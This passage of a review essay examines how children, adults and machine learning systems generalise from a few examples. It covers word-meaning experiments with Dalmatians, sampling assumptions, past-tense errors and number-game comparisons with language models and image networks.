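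A simple experiment could separate these explanations. Adults and infants would hear the same *di* strings, with the number of different strings and the number of repetitions varied separately. If simplicity and fit explain the results, adults should also treat *di* as part of the pattern after only a few different strings. If infants are more cautious by nature, they should generalise more narrowly than adults at every amount of exposure. Given the recent replications, the infant half would need hundreds of participants or a better measure than listening time. The ManyBabies researchers are already trying two alternatives, changes in pupil size and light-based brain imaging.

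## What makes people narrow a generalisation

After 128 training words, the adults in Linzen and Gallagher's study still accepted pairs of consonants they had never heard. But in experiments on the meanings of new words, three examples can be enough to make people give up a broad guess. The examples fit the broad guess in both cases, so the difference must come from how people weigh the examples or from something else in the situation.

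### One Dalmatian or three

Suppose someone points at a Dalmatian and says, "This is a fep." The word could mean "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". If the speaker then calls two more Dalmatians feps, all three meanings still fit, but it seems odd that none of the examples is another kind of dog. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this a suspicious coincidence. They wanted to know whether it affects which meaning people infer, because a learner who only rules out contradicted meanings would have no reason to respond to the extra Dalmatians.

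The researchers told 22 adults that a puppet called Mr. Frog spoke another language and needed help finding things. On each trial, the adults saw one or three pictures with a new name, then picked everything else they thought had that name from 24 other pictures. When the examples included a Dalmatian, the 24 pictures showed two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals and sixteen vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used green peppers and yellow trucks in the same way.

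Xu and Tenenbaum then tested 36 three- and four-year-olds with real toys. Some of the children seemed reluctant to pick more than a few toys, so the experimenter tested another 36 by holding up ten toys one at a time and asking, "Is this a fep?" In the table, dogs stand for all three kinds of object. The first figure in each cell is the share of other dogs that people accepted, and the second is the share of other animals.

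| Examples of the new word | Adults | Children choosing freely | Children answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% / 9% | 31% / 3% | 40% / 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% / 1% | 13% / 3% | 6% / 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% / 4% | 47% / 15% | 75% / 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% / 87% | 53% / 43% | 88% / 62% |

(In the yes-or-no version, terriers replaced the Dalmatians, which some children had found unusually interesting.)

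Any learner should widen the word's meaning after seeing three different dogs, since they rule out "Dalmatian". The second row is the important one, because three Dalmatians rule out no meanings that one Dalmatian doesn't. The adults saw the single examples first and the sets of three later, so some may have responded to the change. This can't explain the children's results, because each child saw only single examples or only sets of three.

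The yes-or-no version also separated the number of examples from the number of times children heard the word. The experimenter named one toy three times for some children, and named three different toys once each for others. Only the children who saw three toys narrowed the meaning sharply. They seem to have kept track of how many toys had the name, which a simple tally of how often the word and a dog occurred together would not capture.

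After hearing a new word applied to one Dalmatian, adults extended it to other dogs about twice as often as children did. Psychologists call "dog" a basic-level category, the middle level of generality at which people usually name things. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from long experience that new nouns tend to refer to basic-level categories.

### Showing the examples one at a time

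Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, proposed instead that people narrow a generalisation by comparing the examples, without needing to reason about coincidence. People who see three almost identical dogs side by side can notice the details they share, such as the spots, and those details then guide their choices. People seldom meet three Dalmatians at once outside the laboratory, so the effect might have little to do with ordinary word learning.

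When Spencer and colleagues showed 19 adults the examples together, the adults accepted 48% of the basic-level matches after one example and 11% after three. The effect reversed when another 20 adults saw the three examples in turn, for one second each. They accepted 31% after one example and 53% after three. A third group of 19 saw six examples in turn and accepted 52%, against 40% after one, but the difference was not significant. If the number of examples were what mattered, six should have narrowed the meaning much more than three.

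But the order of the trials had changed as well. In the experiments that showed examples in turn, everyone saw the sets of three or six before the single examples. Spencer and colleagues ran two more experiments with this order and simultaneous pictures. People accepted 25% after one example and 17% after three in the first experiment, and 16% and 11% in the second. The original gap of 38 points had shrunk to 8 and 4, which suggests that order did matter, although Spencer and colleagues concluded that it made no difference.

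Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, settled most of this dispute with 12 online experiments of 50 adults each. They varied the timing, the order and grouping of trials, and whether the single example and the set of three had the same name. The table gives each experiment's effect size as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means three examples narrowed the meaning. Xu and Tenenbaum's first two experiments had effects of 2.0 and 1.0 by the same measure.

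| | Single examples first | Sets of three first |
|---|---|---|
| Examples shown together | 1.27, 1.20, 1.10 | 0.02, −0.02, −0.04 |
| Examples shown in turn | 1.43, 1.24, 1.27 | −0.43, −0.30, −0.18 |

The effect is large when single examples come first, but it disappears or slightly reverses when they come second, whatever the timing. An analysis that included the earlier experiments found that order changed the effect by 1.44. Timing changed it by 0.16, which was not significant.

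Lewis and Frank think that people who have already seen three Dalmatians treat a later single one as the fourth in the series. Four Dalmatians in a row would be an even greater coincidence if the word had a broader meaning, so people keep the narrow one. But the result was the same when the fourth Dalmatian had a new name, which should have marked it as an example of something else. Lewis and Frank suspect that people paid little attention to the names. People may also have kept choosing only Dalmatians because they had just done so for several trials. Whichever is right, three examples can narrow a meaning when people see them one after another.

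### Examples met on separate occasions

In Lewis and Frank's experiments, the examples were never more than a few seconds apart, but a child may hear *Dalmatian* in March and not again until May, with thousands of other words in between.

Experiments have found much less narrowing when the examples are spread out and people are learning other words at the same time. In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, adults who saw three Dalmatians with the same new name on separate occasions still mostly took the name to mean "dog". Seeing five Dalmatians instead of three made no difference. Wang and Trueswell (2019), in *Spotting Dalmatians*, found the same preference for "dog" in 32 children aged three to five, even when a word had only named Dalmatians.

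The children did take the first word to mean "Dalmatian" if they were also learning a name for other kinds of dog. In a second experiment with 20 children, some chose the narrow meaning after hearing "It's a kind of dog." Wang and Trueswell conclude that learners remember a meaning from one occasion to the next, rather than a collection of examples. If a child decides at the first Dalmatian that the word means "dog", and remembers only that, every later Dalmatian will fit that meaning. Counting examples can narrow a meaning only if the learner remembers them.

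A contrasting word can narrow a generalisation even after a single example. Choe and Papafragou (2023), in *The acquisition of subordinate nouns as pragmatic inference*, showed adults a red apple called a "mipen", followed in some cases by a green apple called a "kalmick". The second name removed the usual preference for the basic-level meaning ("apple"). An unnamed green apple did not have this effect. Choe and Papafragou propose that the second name reveals how specific the speaker means to be. A speaker who has separate words for red and green apples probably doesn't use either of them for apples in general.

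*The blowfish effect* (2019) reports that children and adults infer a narrower meaning from a single example when it is an unusual member of its category, as a blowfish is among fish, than when it is a typical one. The number of examples can't explain the difference, because it is one in both cases.

### Strong and weak sampling

Whether repeated examples should narrow a category depends on how someone chose them. Under strong sampling, the examples come from the category itself, as when a teacher picks out feps to show a child. Under weak sampling, someone picks things without regard to the category and then finds out whether each one belongs.

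In an imaginary toy shop, 100 of the 400 toys are dogs, and 20 of those are Dalmatians. A learner initially thinks *fep* is ten times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". Under strong sampling, a speaker who wants to show a fep picks a particular Dalmatian with probability 1/20 if the word means "Dalmatian" and 1/100 if it means "dog". Each Dalmatian shown therefore favours the narrow meaning by 5 to 1, and three favour it by 125 to 1.

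Under weak sampling, the speaker picks a toy at random from the whole shop and says whether it is a fep. Under either meaning, the probability of picking a particular Dalmatian is 1/400 and the answer is "yes", so the odds between the two meanings stay the same however many Dalmatians the learner sees.

Learners may also be unsure which situation they are in. If they give strong sampling a weight of θ, the probability of picking a particular Dalmatian is

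θ ÷ (size of the category) + (1 − θ) ÷ (number of toys in the shop)

When θ is 0.1, this is 0.00725 if *fep* means "Dalmatian" and 0.00325 if it means "dog", so each example favours the narrow meaning by about 2.2 to 1. The table shows how confident the learner is that *fep* includes other dogs.

| Dalmatians called feps | Strong sampling | One-tenth strong | Weak sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
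| 1 | 67% | 82% | 91% |
| 3 | 7% | 47% | 91% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 8% | 91% |

Two further studies, both from around the time of their main paper, are relevant to whether people make this distinction. In the one by Xu and Tenenbaum, some learners chose the extra examples themselves. They generalised more broadly than learners whose teacher had chosen the same number and kind of examples, so the number alone can't have caused the narrowing. Lewis and Frank supported the finding in a 2016 replication.

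Hyowon Gweon, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz (2010) looked for the same sensitivity in infants of about 15 months. An experimenter took blue balls from a box and squeezed them to make them squeak. She then handed the infant a yellow ball to see whether they would try to make it squeak. The box held either mostly blue balls or mostly yellow ones. Suppose the experimenter picks at random from the balls that squeak. If all the balls squeak and a quarter are blue, she will pick three blue balls only once in 64 times, so three blue balls are good evidence that only blue ones squeak. If three-quarters are blue, the same three balls favour that conclusion by only 2.4 to 1. One blue ball from the mostly yellow box favours it by 4 to 1.

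The infants' behaviour roughly matched these numbers. They were less inclined to squeeze the yellow ball after seeing the experimenter take three blue balls from the mostly yellow box than after seeing her take three from the mostly blue box, or only one from the mostly yellow box. When her actions showed that she wasn't selecting balls that squeaked, the infants took this into account. Gweon and colleagues found this pattern over five experiments, but the groups were small. Given how infant studies of syllable patterns have fared in replication, a larger test would be welcome.

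Adults differ widely in what they assume about how examples were chosen. Daniel Navarro, Matthew Dry and Michael Lee (2012) gave people a few values on a scale and asked how far the category behind them extended. They estimated each person's θ, the weight on strong sampling, from how the answers tightened as more values came in. Most people's answers fitted a mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the weights varied greatly between people and also depended on how the information was arranged. A group average can therefore be misleading, because a moderate amount of narrowing might mean that everyone narrows moderately, or that some people narrow a lot and others hardly at all.

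A mixture could also explain why Linzen and Gallagher's adults kept accepting the consonant they never heard, long after a learner who assumed random draws should have stopped. With θ at 0.1 and twelve consonants in all, each word favours the narrower rule by only 1.04 to 1, instead of 6 to 5. If the odds start at 20 to 1 for the broad rule, they are still almost 5 to 1 after forty words. The same θ would make someone quite unsure about *fep* after three Dalmatians, because the toy shop has five times as many dogs as Dalmatians, while the broad rule has only one more consonant than the narrow one.

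### From *held* to *holded* and back

Children's speech lets researchers study how generalisations narrow over years instead of minutes. An English-speaking child often says *held* at first, later says *holded* as well, and eventually returns to using only *held*. One child, Adam, used irregular past tenses correctly for months before he said *feeled*. Researchers disagree about how common such errors are and what ends them.

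Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and colleagues (1992) collected 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs by 83 children. They confirmed that children use the correct forms for a long period before their first error, but found that errors are rare even afterwards, with a median rate of 2.5%. They argued that a child who knows *held* also knows that *holded* is wrong, because children assume that a verb has one past tense unless they hear two. Knowing the irregular form therefore blocks the rule that adds *-ed*. On this account, *holded* is a slip children make when they can't retrieve *held* quickly enough, and practice in retrieving it removes the error. Children therefore don't have an overgeneral rule that they must unlearn by counting the forms adults use.

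Maratsos objects in *More overregularizations after all* that a child's average error rate can be low even if errors were common for a period. He favours a competition account, in which the child at first accepts both *held* and *holded*, then settles on *held* because it is the only one the child keeps hearing. How long this takes depends on how often the verb comes up. The recordings also capture only around 45 minutes of speech a week, which Maratsos estimates is about one-fiftieth of what Adam said.

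An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a child needs to hear an irregular form 200 times before dropping the regular one, and that the error rate falls steadily from 50% to zero over that time, averaging 25%. Suppose also that the child says each form as often as they hear it, and that recording lasts 150 weeks.

| | Common verb | Less common verb |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per week | 100 | 4 |
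| Length of the error period | 2 weeks | 50 weeks |
| Errors the child makes | 50 | 50 |
| Errors in the recordings | 1 | 1 |
| All past-tense uses in the recordings | 300 | 12 |
| Recorded error rate | 0.3% | 8% |

The child goes through the same learning process with both verbs, but the common one appears almost free of errors. It also dominates the overall error rate, which is 0.6% for the two verbs combined. Maratsos found a real case of this in recordings of a boy called Abe. Abe's most common irregular verb, *say*, had a low error rate and counted almost twice as much towards his overall rate as all his rarest verbs together, which had a very high error rate.

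Marcus and colleagues knew that some children use both forms of a verb for weeks or months, sometimes within one recording, and they attributed this to occasional memory failures. Maratsos thinks the errors are too frequent for that. He argues that Abe's records are incompatible with any plausible version of blocking, and that Adam and Sarah probably also had periods of frequent errors after they had learned the irregular forms.

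Both accounts predict fewer errors with verbs that parents use often, because hearing a form strengthens a child's memory of it and gives the child more evidence for it. The overall error rate therefore can't show which account is right. Frequent recordings of children in the weeks just after they learn an irregular form would be more informative, since only the competition account predicts many errors then.

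### How verbs lose their extra uses

The error *holded* competes directly with the correct form *held*, but errors like *I disappeared the rabbit* have no such competitor. *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott, 2010) reviews two explanations of how children stop making these errors, both of which rely on what the child hears.

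Entrenchment is the idea that every use of a verb in a familiar pattern makes a new pattern less acceptable. Each time a child hears *The rabbit disappeared*, *She disappeared the rabbit* would become slightly less acceptable to them. Pre-emption is the idea that a sentence has this effect only if the speaker could have used the new pattern to say the same thing, as with *She made the rabbit disappear*.

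Several studies that Perfors and colleagues cite support the idea that repetition matters. Children and adults judge an error to be worse when the verb is common, and children as young as two and a half or three make more errors with rare verbs. Children from about four and a half also respond to competing ways of saying something, but there is little evidence from younger children. The effect of frequency doesn't by itself favour entrenchment, because a common verb usually also occurs more often in competing sentences. To separate entrenchment from the effect of competing sentences, an experimenter would have to vary those sentences while keeping the verb's total frequency the same.

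Meaning also limits what children generalise. The pattern in *Debbie gave Dean a pretzel* tends to go with a change of possession, and children take this into account when they use new verbs. Meaning can't explain everything, since *tell* allows the pattern and *confess* doesn't, although they mean nearly the same thing. Children still have to learn some exceptions verb by verb.

### Learning from failed predictions

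Entrenchment and pre-emption describe which sentences count as evidence, but not how a child might register something that never happens. *Error and expectation in language learning* (Ramscar, Dye and McCauley, 2013) borrows an answer from animal research. Robert Rescorla showed in 1968 that rats learn to fear a tone that comes before a mild electric shock. Other rats, which received the same number of tones with shocks plus many tones without them, feared the tone much less. If rats learned only from how often tone and shock occurred together, both groups would have feared the tone equally. The extra tones mattered because the rats expected a shock that didn't come.

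In models of this kind of learning, an expectation changes in proportion to how wrong it was. Suppose a child who sees several mice expects a word ending in *-s* with a strength of 0.8, and the expectation falls by a tenth each time the child hears *mice* instead. It is 0.72 after the first time and 0.28 after the tenth. The child doesn't need to compare rules or consciously notice that *mouses* is missing.

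Different features of the scene also compete to predict the word. If a rat already expects a shock from a tone, it learns little about a light that comes on at the same time, because the tone already predicts the shock. Similarly, a child has to discover whether a word ending goes with several things of any kind or only with several things of a particular kind. What the child learns from one plural therefore depends on what they have learned from others.

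Ramscar and colleagues' model made the surprising prediction that practice with regular plurals such as *rats* would increase errors like *mouses* early in learning but reduce them later. They tested this by giving four- and six-year-olds a memory task with things whose names have regular plurals. Errors on irregular plurals went up among the four-year-olds and down among the six-year-olds.

The task contained none of the irregular plurals but still changed how children used them, which is good evidence against the idea that a child simply adds up the times they have heard *mice*. It doesn't show that prediction error is the only cause of recovery, because a memory task may also give children practice in retrieving words, and Marcus and colleagues expect better retrieval to reduce errors. Their account less easily explains why the task had the opposite effect at age four.

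### Learning how strict verbs are

How much a verb's absence from a sentence pattern should count against using it there also depends on how other verbs behave. In a 2008 study by Elizabeth Wonnacott and colleagues, adults learned one of two artificial languages with eight verbs and two sentence patterns. In one language every verb occurred in both patterns, and in the other each verb occurred in only one. When the adults then met a new verb, those who had learned the first language readily used it in both patterns, while those who had learned the second assumed it belonged in only one. Later work with five- and six-year-olds, using nouns and particles instead of verbs, had similar results.

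Perfors and colleagues explain this with the model that Kemp and colleagues had applied to bags of marbles. Each verb is a bag and each use of it is a marble, whose colour stands for the sentence pattern, so a small α now means that each verb keeps to one pattern. If the two patterns are equally common overall, and a learner has heard a verb *n* times in one pattern and never in the other, the chance that its next use will be in the other pattern is

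(α ÷ 2) ÷ (n + α)

| Uses heard, all in one pattern | Most verbs take both (α = 10) | Most verbs take one (α = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1% |
| 10 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.02% |

Repetition narrows the verb's use in both columns, so the model produces something like entrenchment without a separate mechanism for it. But one example in a strict language narrows the verb's use more than fifty do in a flexible one. English falls in between, because some verbs of giving take both patterns and others only one. The extended model handles this by sorting verbs into classes, as it did with solid objects and substances. It learned which verbs of giving take both patterns from speech to children, and like children, it made more errors with rare verbs.

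The model counts examples, as Dowman's simplicity model does, but it also learns how much weight to give each count. Wonnacott's results with adults support this addition directly, because the same evidence about a new verb led participants to different conclusions depending on the language. The model's success with real verbs is weaker evidence, because other models can also reproduce a pattern in which rare verbs attract more errors.

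### How much speech a restriction needs

*The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition* (Hsu and Chater, 2010) estimates how much English children would need to hear to learn the restrictions on 19 constructions. As in the simulation by Onnis and colleagues, a restriction is worth learning once it has saved more bits than it takes to state. Hsu and Chater use five collections of English to find how often each construction occurs, and so how quickly the savings add up.

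Verb counts from Onnis and colleagues illustrate how the time needed can vary with a verb's frequency. Suppose that a ban on using *fall* with an object takes 60 bits to encode, as does a similar ban for *disappear*, and that each ban saves one bit whenever its verb occurs. A learner would need to hear either verb 60 times to recover those bits. In speech to children, *fall* occurs about once in 3,400 words and *disappear* about once in 137,000, so this would take about 200,000 words for *fall* and 8 million for *disappear*.

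Hsu and Chater's estimates of the learning time needed run from months to more than a lifetime. At the short end, a child could plausibly learn the restriction from the sentences alone. The estimates assume an ideal learner who is already comparing the right two grammars, so real children should need at least as long.

The long estimates could mean that children have other help, such as the situation, tone of voice or inborn knowledge. They could also mean that the researchers have described the rule too narrowly. English speakers can shorten *want to* in *Which team do you wanna beat?* but not in *Which team do you wanna win?* Few examples are relevant to this restriction if it is a fact about *want to* alone. If it follows from a more general rule about English sentences, other constructions also provide evidence for it, and a child might hear enough examples much sooner.

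## Do machines and people generalise alike from the same examples?

In the studies so far, people and machines have mostly learned different things. A direct comparison gives both the same few examples and tests them on the same new cases. Lake and Baroni did this with coloured circles, but they had trained their network to make human-like errors, which guaranteed some resemblance. The comparison is more informative when the system has not been trained to imitate people at the task.

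Two learners can be equally accurate and still generalise differently. Both might get 80% of the test items right, but one might fail on unusual shapes and the other on unusual sizes. When several rules fit the examples, there is no correct answer to score, so experimenters can only compare which new cases each learner accepts.

### The number game

Joshua Tenenbaum introduced a simple task of this kind in 1999. A computer program produces whole numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees a few of them and judges whether the program would produce others. After seeing 2, 16 and 4, people tend to accept 8 and 32 but not 12, as if the rule were "powers of two". The rules "even numbers" and "numbers from 2 to 16" fit the examples just as well.

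Tenenbaum's explanation relies on the size principle. There are 7 powers of two up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so each example favours the powers of two over the even numbers by 50 to 7, and three examples favour them by about 364 to 1. The range from 2 to 16 contains 15 numbers, so the same three examples favour the powers of two over that range by about 10 to 1. Tenenbaum's model assigns a prior probability to many rules and ranges, applies the size principle, and adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include the number in question.

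In 2016, Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi published 272,700 answers from 606 people about 255 sets of one to four example numbers. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the same 255 sets to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it about every number from 1 to 100, ten times each, and compared its answers with those of people and of Tenenbaum's model.

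People and o1-mini differed most clearly after a single example. When people saw only 15, they accepted some numbers close to it and some that shared a property with it, such as other multiples of 5. o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. After two numbers far apart, such as 15 and 70, both people and o1-mini settled on a rule that covered them. After two numbers close together, such as 3 and 10, people became gradually less willing to accept a number the further it was from the examples, but o1-mini did not. By the fourth example, o1-mini was about as close to Tenenbaum's model as people were.

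After seeing one number, o1-mini behaved more like the minimal generalisation learner, which also does not generalise beyond a single example. This suggests that generalising most broadly from the first example is not a general feature of learning.

### Which parts of the model fit

To find out why the answers differed, Bazigaran and Sohn removed parts of the Bayesian model and measured how far each version's answers were from those of people and of o1-mini. The measure runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for completely different ones.

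| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, settings tuned to each learner | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores priors and uses only the best-fitting hypothesis | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version fits o1-mini best, and the sizes of the model's hypotheses explain why. They include ranges one number long. After 15, the hypothesis "15 and nothing else" gives the example a probability of 1, against 1/20 for "multiples of 5". A learner with no priors that sees a single example will therefore always repeat it. After 15 and 70, the smallest range that fits contains 56 numbers, while "multiples of 5" still contains only 20, so the learner switches to "multiples of 5". The hypothesis with the highest likelihood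 here is the smallest one that fits, so the learner follows the Subset Principle.

Bazigaran and Sohn also conclude that o1-mini prefers rules to ranges more strongly than people do, because the setting tuned to o1-mini gave rules all the prior probability, while the setting tuned to people gave them 90%. This conclusion is less secure, because a model with no ranges can't use "15 and nothing else", the hypothesis that best describes what o1-mini did after one example. That model's distance of 0.49 is also worse than the 0.42 of the version that could use this hypothesis.

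The results for people don't clearly support the size principle. With standard settings, the model came slightly closer to people without the principle (0.33) than with it (0.36). The tuned model came closer still (0.30), but Bazigaran and Sohn tuned only the version with the principle, so comparing 0.30 with 0.33 isn't fair. The data are much stronger evidence that people bring priors to the game than that they count the members of each category.

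Comparing a machine's answers with those of one particular Bayesian model gives only a rough measure of how human they are, because another model may fit people's answers better. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), AI agents searched for a better model, starting from Tenenbaum's model and two by Bigelow and Piantadosi, and found one that fitted people more closely.

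### What the instructions supply

Other language models make the opposite error and generalise too broadly. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) gave five models the number game, with a plain question about whether the program would also produce a certain number. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered yes 85% of the time, compared with 24% for people. Language models also differ from one another in how they generalise from one number, as Bazigaran and Sohn likewise found that Llama-3-8B sometimes accepted nearly every number, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely went beyond the examples.

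Padmanabhan and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed properties of each number before asking the question, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square, a perfect cube and a power of two. With this prompt, GPT-4o behaved much like people. The more examples it was given, the more often it chose the narrowest rule that fitted them. It had hardly done this with the plain prompt, although it could answer almost any direct question about which numbers were even, prime or divisible by 7. GPT-4o also improved when the prompt included two worked examples whose answers named a property the numbers shared.

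So GPT-4o had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it until the prompt brought it up. It is debatable whether such prompting makes the second comparison fairer. People received no list of properties, and a list that mentions "power of two" but never "between 10 and 20" steers the model towards one kind of hypothesis. But people gave an average of 450 answers each, so they had plenty of time to learn what sort of rules the game might involve, whereas each plain prompt contained one set of numbers and one question. The prompt with worked examples may have given the model some of what people learned as they played.

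All these models are now old, and current ones usually reason at length before they answer, which may have the same effect as the longer prompts. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, includes newer models and an item from the number game. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 people accepted 41, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accepted it every time. All four numbers are odd, so these models seem to have inferred a broad rule that most people did not. Wu and colleagues chose the item because people and models disagreed about it, so it can't show how often they disagree. It does show that a newer model can generalise more broadly than people, unlike o1-mini, which generalised more narrowly.

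### Many people and one model

The 18% comes from different people, while the models' unanimous answers come from repeated runs of the same system. Most of these studies make a similar comparison, which can mislead for reasons unrelated to how people or models generalise.

Suppose ten people see the number 15. Five are certain that the rule is "multiples of 5" and five are certain that it is "from 10 to 20". All ten accept 20 as another example, five accept 50 and five accept 17. The averages look like the answers of one person who is unsure which rule is right, although everyone in the group is certain. A model that picked "multiples of 5" in every run would look far more rigid than the group average, even though each person is just as rigid as the model.

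Bazigaran and Sohn infer that people average over many hypotheses, because the version of the Bayesian model that used only the most probable hypothesis fitted people badly (0.60, against 0.36 for the full model). But each human figure was an average over at least nine people, so the same result could arise if each person followed a single hypothesis and different people chose different ones. Fitting the model to each person separately would help to decide between these explanations.

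Wu and colleagues measured how much less language models vary in their answers than people do. They collected 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning, such as judging causes or guessing what someone wants, and ran 50 models ten times on each question. On a typical question, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus.

One remedy is to ask the model to estimate how a group of people would answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this reduced the median distance between its answers and people's on text experiments from 0.29 to 0.11. However, this measures a different ability, because a model may predict that some people would accept 17 after seeing 15 without ever being inclined to accept it itself.

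Comparing averages avoids some of the problem, but a gap remains. In the text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. Wu and colleagues estimate that a second group of people would account for 93%. Noise in the original data can't explain much of the gap. When they repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants, the new averages accounted for 84% of the variation in the original ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's averages accounted for 62%.

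Better reasoning by the models doesn't seem to explain the gap either. On the eleven experiments that had right answers, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Descriptions of the experiments might also have been in the models' training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the original paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but how accurately it guessed the titles had no clear relation to how closely it matched people. Few of the 258 experiments involve learning from a handful of examples, so the overall figures measure human-like judgement in general more than generalisation.

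### Curves through a few points

Someone who knows that a plant grew 2 cm with one spoonful of fertiliser and 4 cm with two can guess roughly what three would do. Learning to predict quantities like this needs a bias just as much as learning categories does. A learner biased towards smooth curves generalises more broadly than one biased towards jagged curves, because it uses each point to predict cases far away, while the other relies on a point only when the new case is very close to it.

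Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested which kind of curve language models tend to predict. They generated curves from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. A formula called a kernel determines how closely the heights at two positions tend to agree, and so how smooth the curves are. The prompt gave the models, mainly three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen-3, between 0 and 49 points from a curve as pairs of numbers. The models then predicted the height at a new position.

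Two simple learners served as baselines for the language models. One used the same kernel that had produced the curve, so it had the right bias from the start. The other predicted the height of the nearest point it had seen. With enough points, the language models did almost as well as the first learner and far better than the second, so they weren't just copying the nearest example. The two larger models made smaller errors than the smallest one but didn't differ noticeably from each other.

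Akata and colleagues then inferred the models' bias with a method from research on human learning. After each set of points, a Gaussian process with a given kernel assigns a probability to every possible next prediction. The researchers calculated how probable the language model's predictions were under several kernels, and took the kernel that made them most probable as an estimate of the model's bias. For curves with one input, this was the roughest kernel, whether the true curves were rough or smooth.

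The method tends to favour rough kernels. Suppose that, after some points, a smooth kernel and a rough kernel both give a mean height of 5, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. A prediction of exactly 5 is 5 times as probable under the smooth kernel, but a prediction of 5.3 is 15 times as probable under the rough one. The method will therefore classify a learner that makes one of each prediction as rough, by 3 to 1. Akata and colleagues confirmed the problem by analysing the predictions of a learner that used a smooth kernel, and the method classified that learner as rough too.

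With a correction for this, the language models' predictions sometimes fitted smoother kernels better. They still fitted best when the heights at two points were related only over a fairly short distance, which is some evidence of narrow generalisation. The uncorrected results also changed with the number of inputs. For curves with three or four inputs, the smoothest kernel fitted best, even though the method favoured less smooth ones.

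People, by contrast, appear to favour smooth functions. Akata and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Eric Schulz and colleagues for this, but didn't test people themselves. That study was about how predictable people find different functions, which isn't the same as predicting the next point. The claim that people favour smoother functions than language models do therefore compares results from different tasks, and the measure used for the models has a known fault. The next step is to give people and models the same points, apply the corrected calculation to both, and check that this calculation recovers the bias of an artificial learner whose kernel is known.

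The models' bias was also easy to change. Akata and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in the smallest Qwen model on smooth curves, and the model's errors on new smooth curves fell towards those of the learner with the right kernel. A language model's bias at this task seems to come more from its earlier training than from a fixed limit of its design.

### New objects in photographs

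Psychologists have long held that people can learn a new kind of object from very few pictures, while networks need thousands. *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics* (Huber, Mast and Wichmann, 2024) argues that much of this difference comes from unequal conditions, since a network usually starts untrained, whereas an adult has been looking at objects for decades. The researchers therefore used six networks that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs, and gave people and networks the same 36 pictures of new objects.

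A program generated the objects by simulating biological growth and evolution. They looked like lumpy organisms and belonged to three families, called Lauz, Puns and Eulf. In each of six rounds, people saw each training picture for 0.3 seconds, chose its family and found out whether they were right. They then classified 51 pictures they had never seen, without feedback. The networks went through the same rounds, adjusting their weights only on the training pictures. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

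| | Training pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, last round | 79% | 75% |
| Three older networks, best round | 92% | 75% |
| Three newer networks, best round | 96% | 83% |

On new pictures, the older networks matched people and the newer ones beat them. All of them gained about the same accuracy per training picture. But averaged over the rounds in which learning took place, people did only 0.2 percentage points better on training pictures than on new ones, while the networks did 5 to 26 points better. Huber and colleagues call this a generalisation lag, and suggest that networks first learn features of the particular training pictures while people form a general category straight away.

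The name makes the networks sound slower to generalise than they were. The newer networks had a large gap and still did better than people on new pictures. They may simply have memorised the 36 training pictures better, which was hard for people to do from 0.3-second glimpses. Training pictures correspond to the attested items in the experiments with invented words, and new pictures to the conforming items. People treated both about equally, as Linzen and Gallagher's adults did after five words. The networks favoured familiar items from early on, like the maximum-entropy model of the same experiment.

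The human sample was also small and selected. Of the 12 participants, Huber and colleagues left out one who started above chance and four who showed no clear learning, so the human figures describe seven successful learners. The networks also had an advantage, because their scores come from their best round. Neither choice is unreasonable, but together they make the close match in efficiency hard to interpret. A fairer test would include all participants and fix the stopping point in advance.

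### Similar scores from opposite strengths

A study comparing children with an image network shows that an average can be misleading. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught new categories such as "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven and to an image network trained from 20 different random starts. Each category depended on an object's size, shape or surface pattern. Learners saw six pairs of objects, and the researchers labelled one, three or all six. The pairs were easy to compare in half of the conditions, and in the other half irrelevant differences or similarities obscured the feature that mattered.

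The table averages the published scores over the six combinations of labels and difficulty.

| Feature that defined the category | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 71% | 95% |
| Shape | 93% | 63% |
| Pattern | 88% | 85% |
| All three | 84% | 81% |

The feature that the children found easiest was the one the network found hardest, and vice versa, even though the bottom row shows similar results for both. Extra labels made no reliable difference to the children, who could often learn a shape category from one labelled pair. The network improved from 53% to 80% on shape as the number of labels rose from one to six, but only when the pairs were easy to compare. Qiu and Leong argue that a model explains human learning only if it has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses across conditions as people do, whatever its average.

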